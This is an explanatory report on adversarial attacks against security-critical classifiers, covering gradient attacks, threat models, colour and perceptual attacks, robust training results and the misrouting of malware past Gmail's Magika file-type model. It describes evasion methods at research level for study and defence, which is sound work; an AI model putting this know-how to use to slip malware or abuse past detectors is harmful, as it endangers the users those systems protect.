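# Misuse risk from stronger adversarial attacks on security-critical machine learning systems

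## Adversarial attacks, threat models and why publication matters

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input that makes a machine learning model get that input wrong. The altered input, called an adversarial example, must also still serve the attacker's aim. For instance, a spam message with a few words swapped must still sell pills, and a malicious program padded with harmless code must still steal passwords.

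*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the first work on adversarial attacks to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam email past the filters of the time and leave it readable. In 2013, two groups working independently found a general method that uses the model's own mathematics to choose the edits, and one of them showed that it fooled deep neural networks for image recognition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning posted online between 2021 and July 2024. Much of that literature concerns harmless errors, such as labelling a photograph of a dog as a cat, but attacks can cause harm when the model is used to protect something.

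### Classifiers that guard something

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a malware detector, which classifies a program file as "benign" or "malware". A neural network classifier takes the file or image as a list of numbers, combines them using parameters fixed during training, and outputs a score for each class. The class with the highest score becomes the label. Some systems instead compare a single score with a threshold, so that a file scoring above 0.5, for example, counts as malware.

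A security-critical classifier's label triggers a protective action, such as blocking a file, sending it to a scanner or stopping a car at a stop sign. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) describes what happens to inputs that such a system flags as bad. A social network, for example, may remove a flagged picture and then throttle, suspend or close the account that uploaded it. The flag depends only on the classifier's output, not on what the picture contains. Attackers can use both false positives, such as a flagged photograph of a puppy, and false negatives, such as an obscene picture that is not flagged.

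### How an attacker finds an adversarial example

An attacker's main tool is the gradient, which engineers also use to train models. In training, engineers compute a loss, a number that is high when the model's scores favour the wrong class and low when they favour the right one. They then compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which shows how much the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly, and they adjust every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and computes the gradient with respect to the input. This shows which way to change each pixel to raise the loss, and the attacker changes the pixels accordingly.

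Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the idea to a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, L the loss and ∇ₓL the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only whether each pixel should go up or down, and the small number ε sets how far every pixel moves.

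Such tiny changes matter because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. In one network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked, an ε of 0.007 equalled the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Shifting every number by that much would move the total by more than 1,000 times the average weight, and no viewer would notice a difference. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they come close because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier.

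Their measurements fit the argument. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they set ε to 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which leaves the digits easy for people to read. The single step gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a stronger network one of 89.4%. After adversarial training, in which a model is trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels, the stronger network's error rate on such examples fell to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the error rate at 86.2%, so the errors are mostly due to the direction of the change. Adversarial training was only a partial remedy, since the retrained network's remaining mistakes had an average confidence of 81.4%.

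Later attacks take many small steps. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual loop, in which the attacker computes the gradient of a loss, takes a step that increases the loss, pulls the result back if it is too far from the original, and repeats, perhaps a thousand times. The attacker chooses the loss, and knowing the defence helps them choose a more effective one. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must defeat, often using a loss that targets the defence's weakest component. Tramèr and colleagues built adaptive attacks on thirteen defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of all thirteen to well below the published claims, even though almost all of the designers had run their own adaptive tests.

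### Threat models and the small-change rule

A claim that a defence works means little unless it states what the attacker may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this statement a threat model, divide it into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and consider it part of the defence. Without a threat model, it may be that no experiment could refute a claim of robustness, or that almost any experiment could, because an attacker with no limits can replace the image with a different one.

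An attack is untargeted if it aims to cause any error, and targeted if it aims to cause one particular wrong label. The defender of a malware detector may care about only one kind of error, a malicious program classified as benign.

For capability, most research uses a small-change rule. Given an original input x and some measure of distance D, an altered input x′ counts as an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and

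D(x, x′) ≤ ε

The reasoning is that a small enough change cannot alter what the input really is, so the correct label stays the same. The distance is usually a norm of the perturbation, which is the list of differences between x′ and x. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, explain the three norms in common use. The table applies them to an invented grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1.

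| Norm | What a bound on it limits | Ten pixels change by 0.5 each | All 10,000 pixels change by 0.01 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | How many pixels change, by any amount | 10 | 10,000 |
| l2 | The straight-line distance between the two images, which many slight changes can keep small | about 1.6 | 1 |
| l∞ | The largest change to any one pixel | 0.5 | 0.01 |

A common budget for small test images is an l∞ norm of 8/255, or about 0.03. A defence built to that budget covers faint changes across the whole image but offers no guarantee against larger changes to ten pixels, even though those changes would meet a strict l0 limit.

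Carlini and colleagues admit that norm bounds are a highly limited model of real threats. A malware author can rewrite as much of a file as necessary, as long as the program still works. Biggio, Corona and colleagues faced a different constraint when they attacked detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013). An attacker cannot feasibly remove content from such a file, and adding content may change several of the detector's measurements at once.

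The rule has lasted because it is precise and because failure under it is informative. Carlini and colleagues judge that a model that cannot withstand tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more realistic freedoms, though a model that withstands them may also fail. The first inference is weaker when the attacker cannot set each number the model receives, which is often true of someone editing a program that must keep working. Researchers still follow the rule despite this limitation. For example, the attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) stays within an l∞ or l2 budget.

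A broader threat model permits kinds or sizes of change that an earlier one excluded, such as a shift in all of an image's colours. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack under a broader threat model does not disprove a claim made under a narrower one. If designers claimed robustness to l2 changes of up to 1.5, for example, only an attack within that limit breaks the claim, though an attack outside it is still useful research. This standard is fair to designers but offers little reassurance to anyone running a mail filter, because spammers need not stay within the limit. Threat models also matter when reading published success rates. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, these rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across threat models.

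### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the gradient directly. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider this unrealistic against most deployed systems because their owners guard the parameters. Researchers study it as the worst case. A defence that holds against white-box attackers should also hold against less informed ones, but a defence that holds against less informed attackers may still fail against white-box ones.

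A black-box attacker lacks the model's parameters and can at most query it. If the model returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores change. If it returns only a label, the attacker can search for the boundary where the label changes, then move along it towards the original input. The first label-only attack needed over 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably. Debenedetti and colleagues measured a median of 328 queries for a later one, RayS, on a standard image classifier.

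That sounds cheap, but 244 of the 328 queries came back with the very label the attacker wanted to escape. On a photo classifier this costs nothing. On a filter that suspends accounts it could end the attack on the first afternoon. Debenedetti and colleagues accordingly propose to measure the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged the number that the system flags, c₀ the small price of any query and c_flagged the much larger extra price of a flagged one. They redesigned existing attacks to make 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, in some cases by sending hundreds of times more harmless ones. The objection in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) is that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender.

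Transfer attacks avoid much of this trouble. The attacker builds an adversarial example on a substitute model, to which they have white-box access, and then uses the example on the target model. This often succeeds because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes. Papernot and colleagues tested it on models that MetaMind, Amazon and Google had trained for them and hosted remotely. They queried each model for labels and trained a substitute on the answers. The adversarial examples they built on the substitutes fooled the MetaMind model 84.24% of the time, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%. Building those substitutes took queries, but *Attacking the First-Principle* (2026) describes an attack on classifiers of compiled program code in which the attacker gets no feedback from the target.

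A "black-box" attacker still has some knowledge of the target. Biggio and Roli point out that anyone who attacks a malware detector knows what it is for and needs some idea of the evidence it uses. For example, padding a file with code that never runs does nothing against a detector that watches what a program does when it runs.

### From a wrong label to a harmful action

An attack of this kind changes a label and nothing else. Whether anyone suffers depends on the action that follows from the label.

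Sometimes the classifier misses a threat. Suppose a firm's mail server holds back any attachment that scores above 0.5 for malware. An attacker alters a password-stealing program until it scores 0.3, so the server delivers it and a bookkeeper opens it. Carlini and Wagner write that an attacker who can evade a malware classifier with slight modifications has defeated its entire purpose.

Attackers can also use a classifier against innocent users. For example, an opponent of a charity that reposts its supporters' pictures on a social network could send it an innocent-looking photograph, altered so that the network's filter labels it obscene. The charity would then lose its account for posting the picture. Biggio and Roli would call the malware case a violation of integrity, since the attacker evades detection while the system runs normally, and they use "availability" for attacks that deny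 legitimate users a service. Lowering a filter's threshold to stop more bad material also makes it easier for an opponent to get good material blocked.

In other systems, the label decides where an input goes next, so a wrong label sends it to the wrong place. For example, a bank might use one model to sort the documents that customers upload and another to detect forged identity papers. A fraudster could alter a forged passport so that the sorting model labels it a utility bill. The passport would then never reach the forgery detector, however good the detector is, and testing the detector alone would not reveal the gap.

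The harm an attack could do is separate from how likely anyone is to attempt it. Researchers often cite the altered road sign that misleads a self-driving car, but Carlini and colleagues note that real adversaries may have little financial reason to try this. Spammers, by contrast, have an obvious financial motive.

### The publication problem

Researchers publish their attacks, frequently with working code, and the same paper helps those who defend a system and those who would attack it.

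Defenders benefit greatly from published attacks. Biggio and Roli contrast a reactive arms race, in which designers repair a system after criminals have broken it, with a proactive one, in which designers simulate attacks before they deploy it. Spam filtering was mostly reactive. Spammers began putting their text inside images in 2005, and filter makers spent the following years catching up. Proactive testing requires strong attacks. Carlini and Wagner devised attacks that succeeded every time against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success of previously known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. They released their code so that others could check new defences before trusting them.

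Published attack code works just as well for someone who intends harm. It spares them the hardest part, which is finding out that a weakness exists and where to attack it. The risk must vary a good deal between attacks. Instructions for attacking a named product with millions of users may endanger people directly, while breaking a defence that exists only in a conference paper does not.

Secrecy is the obvious alternative to publication, but security engineers have long distrusted it. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, which Carlini and colleagues apply to machine learning, designers should assume that the attacker knows how a defence works and should keep secret only something small and replaceable, like a cryptographic key. Fenaux and colleagues offer some evidence in favour of secrecy. They ran nine transfer attacks across 181 image models and found that attackers did better when the substitute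 model and the target were either both defended or both undefended. Announcing that a model has a defence can therefore help an attacker. Against defended models, though, the average gain from matching was as low as 4.6 percentage points of lost accuracy on one dataset and 1.7 on another. An attacker who wrongly assumes that the target is undefended therefore loses little, so hiding the existence of a defence provides little protection.

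Most researchers who worry about misuse choose an option between withholding their findings and publishing them immediately. Under coordinated disclosure, researchers first tell the people who can fix a flaw, then publish after those people have had time to act. This is meant to reduce attackers' advantage while a known flaw remains unfixed.

Papernot and colleagues told all three companies about their attacks. Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the designers of all thirteen defences before submitting their paper, and released all of the attack code. According to CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, guidance from a US centre that handles reports of software flaws, people in security still disagree about when to publish, how much detail to give and whom to tell. CERT/CC gives the argument for waiting, which is that a public warning without a remedy can give attackers the advantage.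 Software makers can usually issue a patch, but the owner of a classifier may have no comparable remedy, since adversarial training, one of the few defences that NIST considers resilient, usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Because attacks transfer between models, other models may also have the same weakness, including some whose owners nobody warned.

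## Colour and perceptual attacks on image classifiers

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued that the small-change rule matches few real security problems. They counted well over fifty recent defence papers that applied the rule to randomly chosen inputs. Few of these papers mentioned a real system, and almost none discussed one at length.

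Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit, and looked for a realistic case of each kind. One of their examples is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture, put a wide border around it or film a television screen. Viewers will notice these changes but won't mind, because they can still watch the fight.

| What the attacker may submit | Realistic case |
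|---|---|
| An altered input that nobody can tell from the original | None found |
| Any alteration that keeps the content | The pirated boxing match |
| Any input that looks unsuspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past face-matching cameras and human guards |
| Any input that carries a given payload | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

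Attackers often benefit from changes that are hard to notice, because the attack may work for longer before anyone detects it. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change will use a visible one.

Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. If a picture of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, shifts one pixel to the left, every pixel changes from black to white or from white to black. This is the largest possible change under the l∞ norm, but a viewer would see the same stripes.

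Gilmer and colleagues tried two crude attacks on the best defence then known for MNIST digits, which nobody had broken within its l∞ limit of 0.3. When they altered only the background, leaving the digit easy to read, the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Their second attack drew a line across the digit at a random angle. It needed no access to the model's parameters and fooled the model after a median of six queries. The defence didn't claim to stop either attack, but their success shows that robustness within the l∞ limit would be of little use to someone running a content filter.

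The simplest attack in the paper is to submit ordinary, unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they raise the error rate on ordinary images. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with the others about how much weight this deserves. He thought it also matters whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them and transfer them between models. He pointed to a comparison in which one defended model was worth its lower accuracy on ordinary images only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

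According to the paper, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the norm bound as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped that its solutions would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best solutions worked by optimising the score directly, and they did not seem to carry over. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of classifiers used in cybersecurity, notes that robustness research still concentrates on images and norm budgets and rarely examines whether the same assumptions suit structured security data.

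### One function for every pixel

One way to broaden the threat model is to allow larger changes as long as they are uniform. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, compared two kinds of change to an input with n features, such as the pixels of an image:

Additive: (x₁, …, xₙ) → (x₁ + δ₁, …, xₙ + δₙ)

Functional: (x₁, …, xₙ) → (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

An additive attack changes each pixel by its own amount δ, while a functional attack applies a single function f to every pixel, so two pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour. This limits which changes are possible, but it leaves edges and shading intact, so each pixel can change more before anyone notices. An attacker could darken a whole photograph quite a bit without making it look wrong, whereas separate changes of that size to each pixel would look like noise.

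Laidlaw and Feizi's main example, ReColorAdv, changes the colours of an image. It treats each colour as a point in a cube, with three coordinates between 0 and 1, and uses a function f to map each point to a new one. The attack lays a grid over the cube and stores an adjustable new colour for each grid point. A colour between grid points gets its new value by trilinear interpolation, an average of the new colours at the eight surrounding grid points that gives nearer points more weight.

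As a one-dimensional example of the same calculation, suppose the grid has points at 0.4 and 0.5, and the attack moves them to 0.43 and 0.51. A value of 0.42 lies a fifth of the way between the original points, so it moves to 0.8 × 0.43 + 0.2 × 0.51 = 0.446.

Two constraints keep the result looking natural:

- **Size.** No coordinate of a grid colour may move by more than a fixed amount. For ordinary red, green and blue values the limit was 0.1, or about 25/255, roughly three times the usual additive budget of 8/255.
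- **Smoothness.** Neighbouring grid colours must move in similar ways. If the attack lightens green, it should lighten yellow-green too.

Without a smoothness constraint, the attack could change many of a picture's colours almost independently, because the grid is so flexible. The red-green-blue version has 25 points along each side, or 15,625 in all, while a picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains at most 1,024 different colours.

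Distances between red-green-blue values correlate only weakly with how different two colours look, so Laidlaw and Feizi also used the CIELUV colour system. CIELUV separates brightness from hue and colourfulness, and distances in it roughly match perceived differences. In one of their examples, the red-green-blue attack left bright green blotches that the CIELUV attack avoided. They also made the CIELUV grid coarser along the brightness axis, because a finer grid sometimes turned the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

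The attack then searches for the f that minimises

L_adv(f, x) + λ · L_smooth(f)

For an attacker who will accept any wrong label, the first term is

L_adv(f, x) = max( g(x̃)_y − max_{i≠y} g(x̃)_i , 0 )

Here x̃ is the recoloured image, y its correct label and g(x̃)_i the model's score for class i. The term measures how far the correct class's score exceeds the highest score of any other class, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. (Laidlaw and Feizi print the subtraction the other way round, which suits an attacker who wants the model to output a particular label y.) L_smooth adds up the differences between the moves of neighbouring grid points, and λ, which Laidlaw and Feizi set to 0.05, is its weight in the total. The attack lowers the total in small gradient steps, so it is a white-box attack, and it clips any move that exceeds the size limit.

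### Combining two kinds of change

An attacker can recolour an image and then adjust its pixels individually. Laidlaw and Feizi proved that this combination can produce images that neither kind of change can produce alone. Their Theorem 1 concerns a greyscale image with at least two pixels. The additive threat model lets each pixel change by up to ε₁, and the functional one multiplies all pixels by a single number c between 1 − ε₂ and 1 + ε₂, where ε₂ is larger than ε₁. The result holds if at least one pixel is brighter than ε₁/ε₂.

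Take an image with two pixels, (0.8, 0.2), an additive bound of 0.03 and scaling of up to 10%. The brightness condition is 0.03/0.1 = 0.3, which the first pixel meets. The attacker scales by 0.9 and then adds (−0.03, +0.03):

(0.8, 0.2) → (0.72, 0.18) → (0.69, 0.21)

An additive attack with a limit of 0.03 could not produce this image, because the first pixel has changed by 0.11. Scaling could not produce it either, because it must use the same factor for both pixels, and the first would need 0.8625 while the second would need 1.05. The factor for the first pixel is also below the permitted minimum of 0.9.

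The general proof uses a slightly simpler image, made by scaling every pixel by 1 − ε₂ and then adding ε₁ to one of them. A bright pixel elsewhere, with original value x, is only scaled, so it changes by ε₂x. This change is more than ε₁ whenever x is greater than ε₁/ε₂, which rules out an additive attack. The bright pixel also fixes the scaling factor at 1 − ε₂, so scaling alone cannot produce the extra ε₁ on the other pixel.

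The proof uses the brightness condition, but the condition is stricter than necessary. Scaling can take a pixel at exactly 0.3 to 0.27, and addition can then take it to 0.24, a larger change than either threat model allows alone. So a defender who exhaustively tests a model against small additive changes, and separately against recolouring, still leaves some images untested. The theorem does not establish whether a model will misclassify those images.

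### The 2019 results

Laidlaw and Feizi tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They attacked a ResNet-32, a fairly small neural network, using the colour attack, an l∞ attack with a budget of 8/255, and StAdv, a spatial attack that shifts pixels by small distances. They trained versions of the network against different combinations of these attacks, and tested another network trained with TRADES, a defence designed to resist additive changes. The table shows the percentage of images that some of these models classified correctly.

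| Training | No attack | Colour | l∞ | Colour + l∞ | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against l∞ | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| Against all three combined | 88.9 | 17.2 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| TRADES | 84.4 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 22.0 | 5.7 |

The 3.0% for the undefended network adds little, since the plain l∞ attack had already reduced that network's accuracy to 0.0%. Colour matters more against the defended models. TRADES kept 53.6% accuracy under the l∞ attack, 22.0% when the attacker could also recolour the image, and 5.7% when the attacker could use spatial shifts as well.

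The 3.6% is harder to interpret because the network's training probably didn't work very well. It had trained against the same combination of attacks used in the test, but it scored only 7.3% against the l∞ attack alone, where a network trained on just that attack scored 30.6%. Laidlaw and Feizi used 100 steps to build each adversarial example during training and 300 during testing. With 100 steps in the test, the network trained on the combination scored 8.8%. They acknowledge that combined attacks need many steps to reach full strength, which means that training against them takes a lot of computation.

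Converting every image to greyscale did not protect an undefended network. Its accuracy still fell to 4.1% under the colour attack, which can change brightness as well as hue. The conversion also reduced its accuracy on ordinary images to 88.3%.

In 2019, Laidlaw and Feizi believed that their combined attack was the strongest known against adversarially trained models. Later training methods have done considerably better against recolouring.

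### Training against a measure of perception

A defender who adds each new attack to the training set as researchers publish it will always be unprepared for the next one. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to prepare for attacks that nobody had invented yet. They trained a model against any change that a person would fail to notice, whether it affects colours, positions or individual pixels.

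This requires a way to compute how different two images look. Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), an existing measure that relies on a neural network trained to classify images. Such a network processes an image in layers, each of which outputs a large set of numbers called activations. LPIPS runs both images through the network, rescales the activations so that large layers do not dominate, and joins them into one long list, φ(x). The distance between two images is the straight-line distance between their lists:

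d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

Perceptual adversarial training uses this distance in place of a pixel norm:

min_θ E [ max_{d(x̃, x) ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x̃), y) ]

The inner problem is to find the altered image x̃ that most increases the loss L while staying within perceptual distance ε of the original. The outer problem is to adjust the model's parameters θ to reduce the average of that loss over the training images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues wrote a fast approximate attack for it. They measured distance with either AlexNet, an older image classifier, or the model they were training.

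#### The human study

One study checked LPIPS against human judgement by recruiting people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then another image for a second, and said whether the two were the same or different. Some pairs contained a natural photograph and an adversarial example made from it, while others contained two identical images. The study covered seven kinds of attack at three strengths each and collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. When the images were identical, participants answered "different" only 4.1% of the time.

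An attack's average LPIPS distance, measured with AlexNet, correlated closely with how often people noticed the attack (r = 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). The pixel-based l2 distance correlated less closely than even LPIPS computed with an untrained network. Because the 0.94 figure is based on averages over whole attacks, LPIPS may be less reliable for a single image. Participants also saw each picture for only a second, and someone with more time and a reason to be suspicious might notice more.

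#### Results on attacks left out of training

The main test used ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Laidlaw and colleagues attacked each model in five ways: l∞, l2, changes to JPEG-compressed data, spatial shifts and recolouring. In the "all five" column, a model gets credit for an image only if it withstands all five attacks. Their own strongest attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), searches directly within the LPIPS bound. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

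| Training | No attack | l∞ | Spatial | Recolouring | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against l∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Against l2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| Against recolouring | 90.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Perceptual | 72.6 | 45.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

Although the perceptual model was not trained on any of the five attacks, it withstood all of them on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for the next best model. Training only against recolouring protected well against recolouring but hardly at all against other attacks.

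Laidlaw and colleagues made a stricter comparison on CIFAR-10, where they also trained a model directly on all four test attacks, using whichever raised the loss most. That model withstood all four on 21.4% of images. The perceptual model that used AlexNet reached 27.8% without training on any of them, and took about a quarter of the time to train. This gain is smaller than the one on ImageNet-100, but it is over a much stronger baseline.

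Laidlaw and colleagues explain the result by comparing distances. Attacks that look about equally strong to people can have very different pixel norms, so an l∞ or l2 limit wide enough to cover them all would ruin the model. LPIPS assigns these attacks similar distances, so one moderate limit can cover them.

#### Costs and limits

On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 94.8% accuracy on unaltered images, while the AlexNet version of perceptual training gave 71.6%, a drop that few owners of a mail filter or a content filter would accept. The version that measured distance with its own activations kept 82.4% accuracy but withstood all four attacks on only 21.9% of images. Against the l∞ attack, the AlexNet version was 28.7% accurate and the other version 30.2%, compared with 49.0% for standard adversarial training. The fast attack used in perceptual training also needs about twice as many forward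 passes through the network as a standard l∞ attack with the same number of steps, and more when a separate network measures the distance.

The defence also fails against LPA, the strongest attack within its own threat model, which reduced the best model's accuracy to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. Laidlaw and colleagues' threat model excludes visible changes, such as a bright patch on part of a picture, even when the main object remains easy to recognise.

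This exclusion raises Gilmer and colleagues' objection again. LPIPS is a much better proxy for human vision than a pixel norm, so using it addresses their complaint about the stripes. But using it still means assuming that the attacker wants to hide the change. A pirate's recording of a boxing match off a television screen is far outside any perceptual limit, and so is an image that a spammer designs from scratch.

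### Unforeseen attacks in 2025 and 2026

More recent work shows better resistance to individual attacks, but very little resistance to an attacker who can choose among many. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested CIFAR-10 models on twelve kinds of attack, including recolouring, spatial shifts and simulated snow. A model trained only against l∞ attacks averaged 48.66% accuracy across the twelve, but classified only 1.31% of images correctly under all twelve.

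They then added a training penalty that discourages the model's scores from changing when someone adds random noise to the image, which raised the 1.31% to 8.36% in the best case. Accuracy rose from 56.27% to 70.00% under recolouring alone, and from 6.34% to 42.25% under spatial shifts. But accuracy fell from 85.53% to 78.04% on ordinary images, and from 50.98% to 40.59% under the original l∞ attack. The 8.36% is a pessimistic figure because a real attacker may not have all twelve attacks, but it is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying different methods until one works.

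Dai and colleagues focus more on updating a model after a new attack appears. In their motivating example, a company deploys a model that resists the known attacks, and then a research group publishes a new one. The company needs to update the model quickly without losing protection against the earlier attacks. They formalise this with a grace period, Δt, during which the model may have a fairly high loss on the known attacks, including the new one. After that, the loss must be back below a stricter limit.

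Continuing to train a model on a new attack alone makes it lose much of its earlier robustness. One model's accuracy under l2 attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.45% after an update against spatial shifts. When Dai and colleagues introduced l2, spatial, l∞ and recolouring attacks in turn and updated only on the newest, the final model withstood all four on 2.49% of images.

The proposed remedy is to keep earlier attacks in the training mix and penalise the model according to how far an attack can move its scores. A theorem justifies the penalty by bounding the gap between a model's losses under two attacks. The bound is a constant times the sum of how far each attack can move the scores, averaged over a sample of images, plus an allowance for sampling error. If neither attack can move the scores far, a model that resists one cannot do much worse against the other.

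With this method, the final model withstood all four attacks on 34.92% of images. Training took 26.86 hours, including 3.35 for the last update. Training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks for each image did slightly better, at 37.44%, but took 61.09 hours. Being able to patch a model in a few hours is encouraging, although CIFAR-10 models are tiny compared with many commercial systems. On the study's two other datasets, training from scratch gave better results than updating.

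Adversarial training may also help attackers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports an experiment with 36 image models in which adversarial examples transferred better to other models when the substitute model used to build them was adversarially trained rather than ordinarily trained. The targets in this comparison were also adversarially trained, which fits Fenaux and colleagues' finding that attackers do better when the substitute and the target are both defended. If this pattern holds, a company that releases a robust model for anyone to download also gives attackers a better substitute for attacking other robust models.

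Some models now do fairly well on large photographs when attackers can make only small changes. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, examined four leading robust classifiers for the full 1,000-class ImageNet. The best classified 79.7% of ordinary images correctly, and 62.3% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with an l∞ budget of 4/255. Reznik and colleagues wanted to know whether such models also agree with people about images that are not small alterations of a photograph.

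One study used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two of four classifiers would give it different labels. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. On the images that targeted it, each classifier agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer at least 85.0% of the time.

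Average agreement across the four classifiers had to be near chance, at about 50%, because the two targeted classifiers always gave opposite answers and a participant could agree with only one of them. One classifier could still have agreed with participants much more often than the others, but none did. Another 17 robust models, which were not used to make the images, give a fairer measure. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, whereas participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

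Reznik and colleagues do not think this shows that adversarial training fails at what it is designed to do. Training within a norm bound specifies how a model should behave on images close to natural photographs. It does not directly specify how the model should behave on images further away, which an attacker who ignores the bound can use. Among the 17 models, higher accuracy under l∞ attack was not significantly associated with greater agreement with people.

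## Malware sent to the wrong scanner in Gmail

An attacker who alters an email attachment has little need to hide the changes from people, because the recipient sees only the document or program that the file's bytes produce, not the bytes themselves. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked the system that checks attachments in Gmail. They fooled a small model that decides which malware scanner should examine each file, rather than the scanners themselves.

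### How Gmail checks attachments

Gmail's most thorough malware scanners are too slow and expensive to run on every attachment, so the system works in three stages:

1. A fast check looks for signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware.
2. If the check finds nothing, one or more routers work out the file's type, for example whether it is a PDF or a Windows program.
3. The file goes to a scanner that specialises in malware of that type.

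One of the routers is Magika, a neural network that Google made public in February 2024. According to Google's *Magika AI powered fast and efficient file type identification* (2024), it also routes files for Google Drive and Safe Browsing, a service that warns people about dangerous websites.

Magika reads 512 bytes from the start of a file, 512 from the middle and 512 from the end, and does not use the file's name. It treats each byte as a number from 0 to 255. From these 1,536 numbers, the version in this study computes a probability for each of 113 file types. Each type has its own threshold, and if no type reaches its threshold, Magika returns a generic label such as "text" or "unknown".

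*Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) reports an average F1 score of 99% for the model on 1.2 million files. For each file type, F1 combines the share of files given that label that belong to the type and the share of files of that type that get the label. The best older tool scored 88% on the types it supported. Fratantonio and colleagues also estimated that Magika sent scanners for Microsoft Office malware several million files a day that the older methods would not have sent them. Gmail's users were probably safer with Magika than without it, as long as nobody attacked it.

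A scanner built for Windows programs is unlikely to recognise a malicious PDF. If an attacker can get Magika to label the PDF as a Windows program, the file never reaches the PDF scanner. Changing the label turned out to take much less work than writing malware that a good specialised scanner misses.

Attackers had already exploited this kind of routing without machine learning. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) examines files that are valid in two or more formats at once and can therefore be sent to the wrong detector. The study found 30 such files in real use and 15 attacks that relied on them, including attacks by two well-known hacking groups.

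### What the attacker can change

Gilmer and colleagues class malware as an input that only has to carry a payload. Nasr and colleagues make a similar argument about altered bytes. Whether a file is malicious depends on what it does when it runs, so a file with 1,000 altered bytes is as dangerous as the original if it still works. Malware authors already encrypt and repackage their programs so that each copy looks different. Altering 100 bytes of a web page is no more conspicuous than altering ten if they are all in a comment that the browser doesn't display.

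Nasr and colleagues still count the altered bytes, which is the l0 norm. The count shows how fragile the model is and helps compare defences, but it isn't a limit that a real attacker would have to respect.

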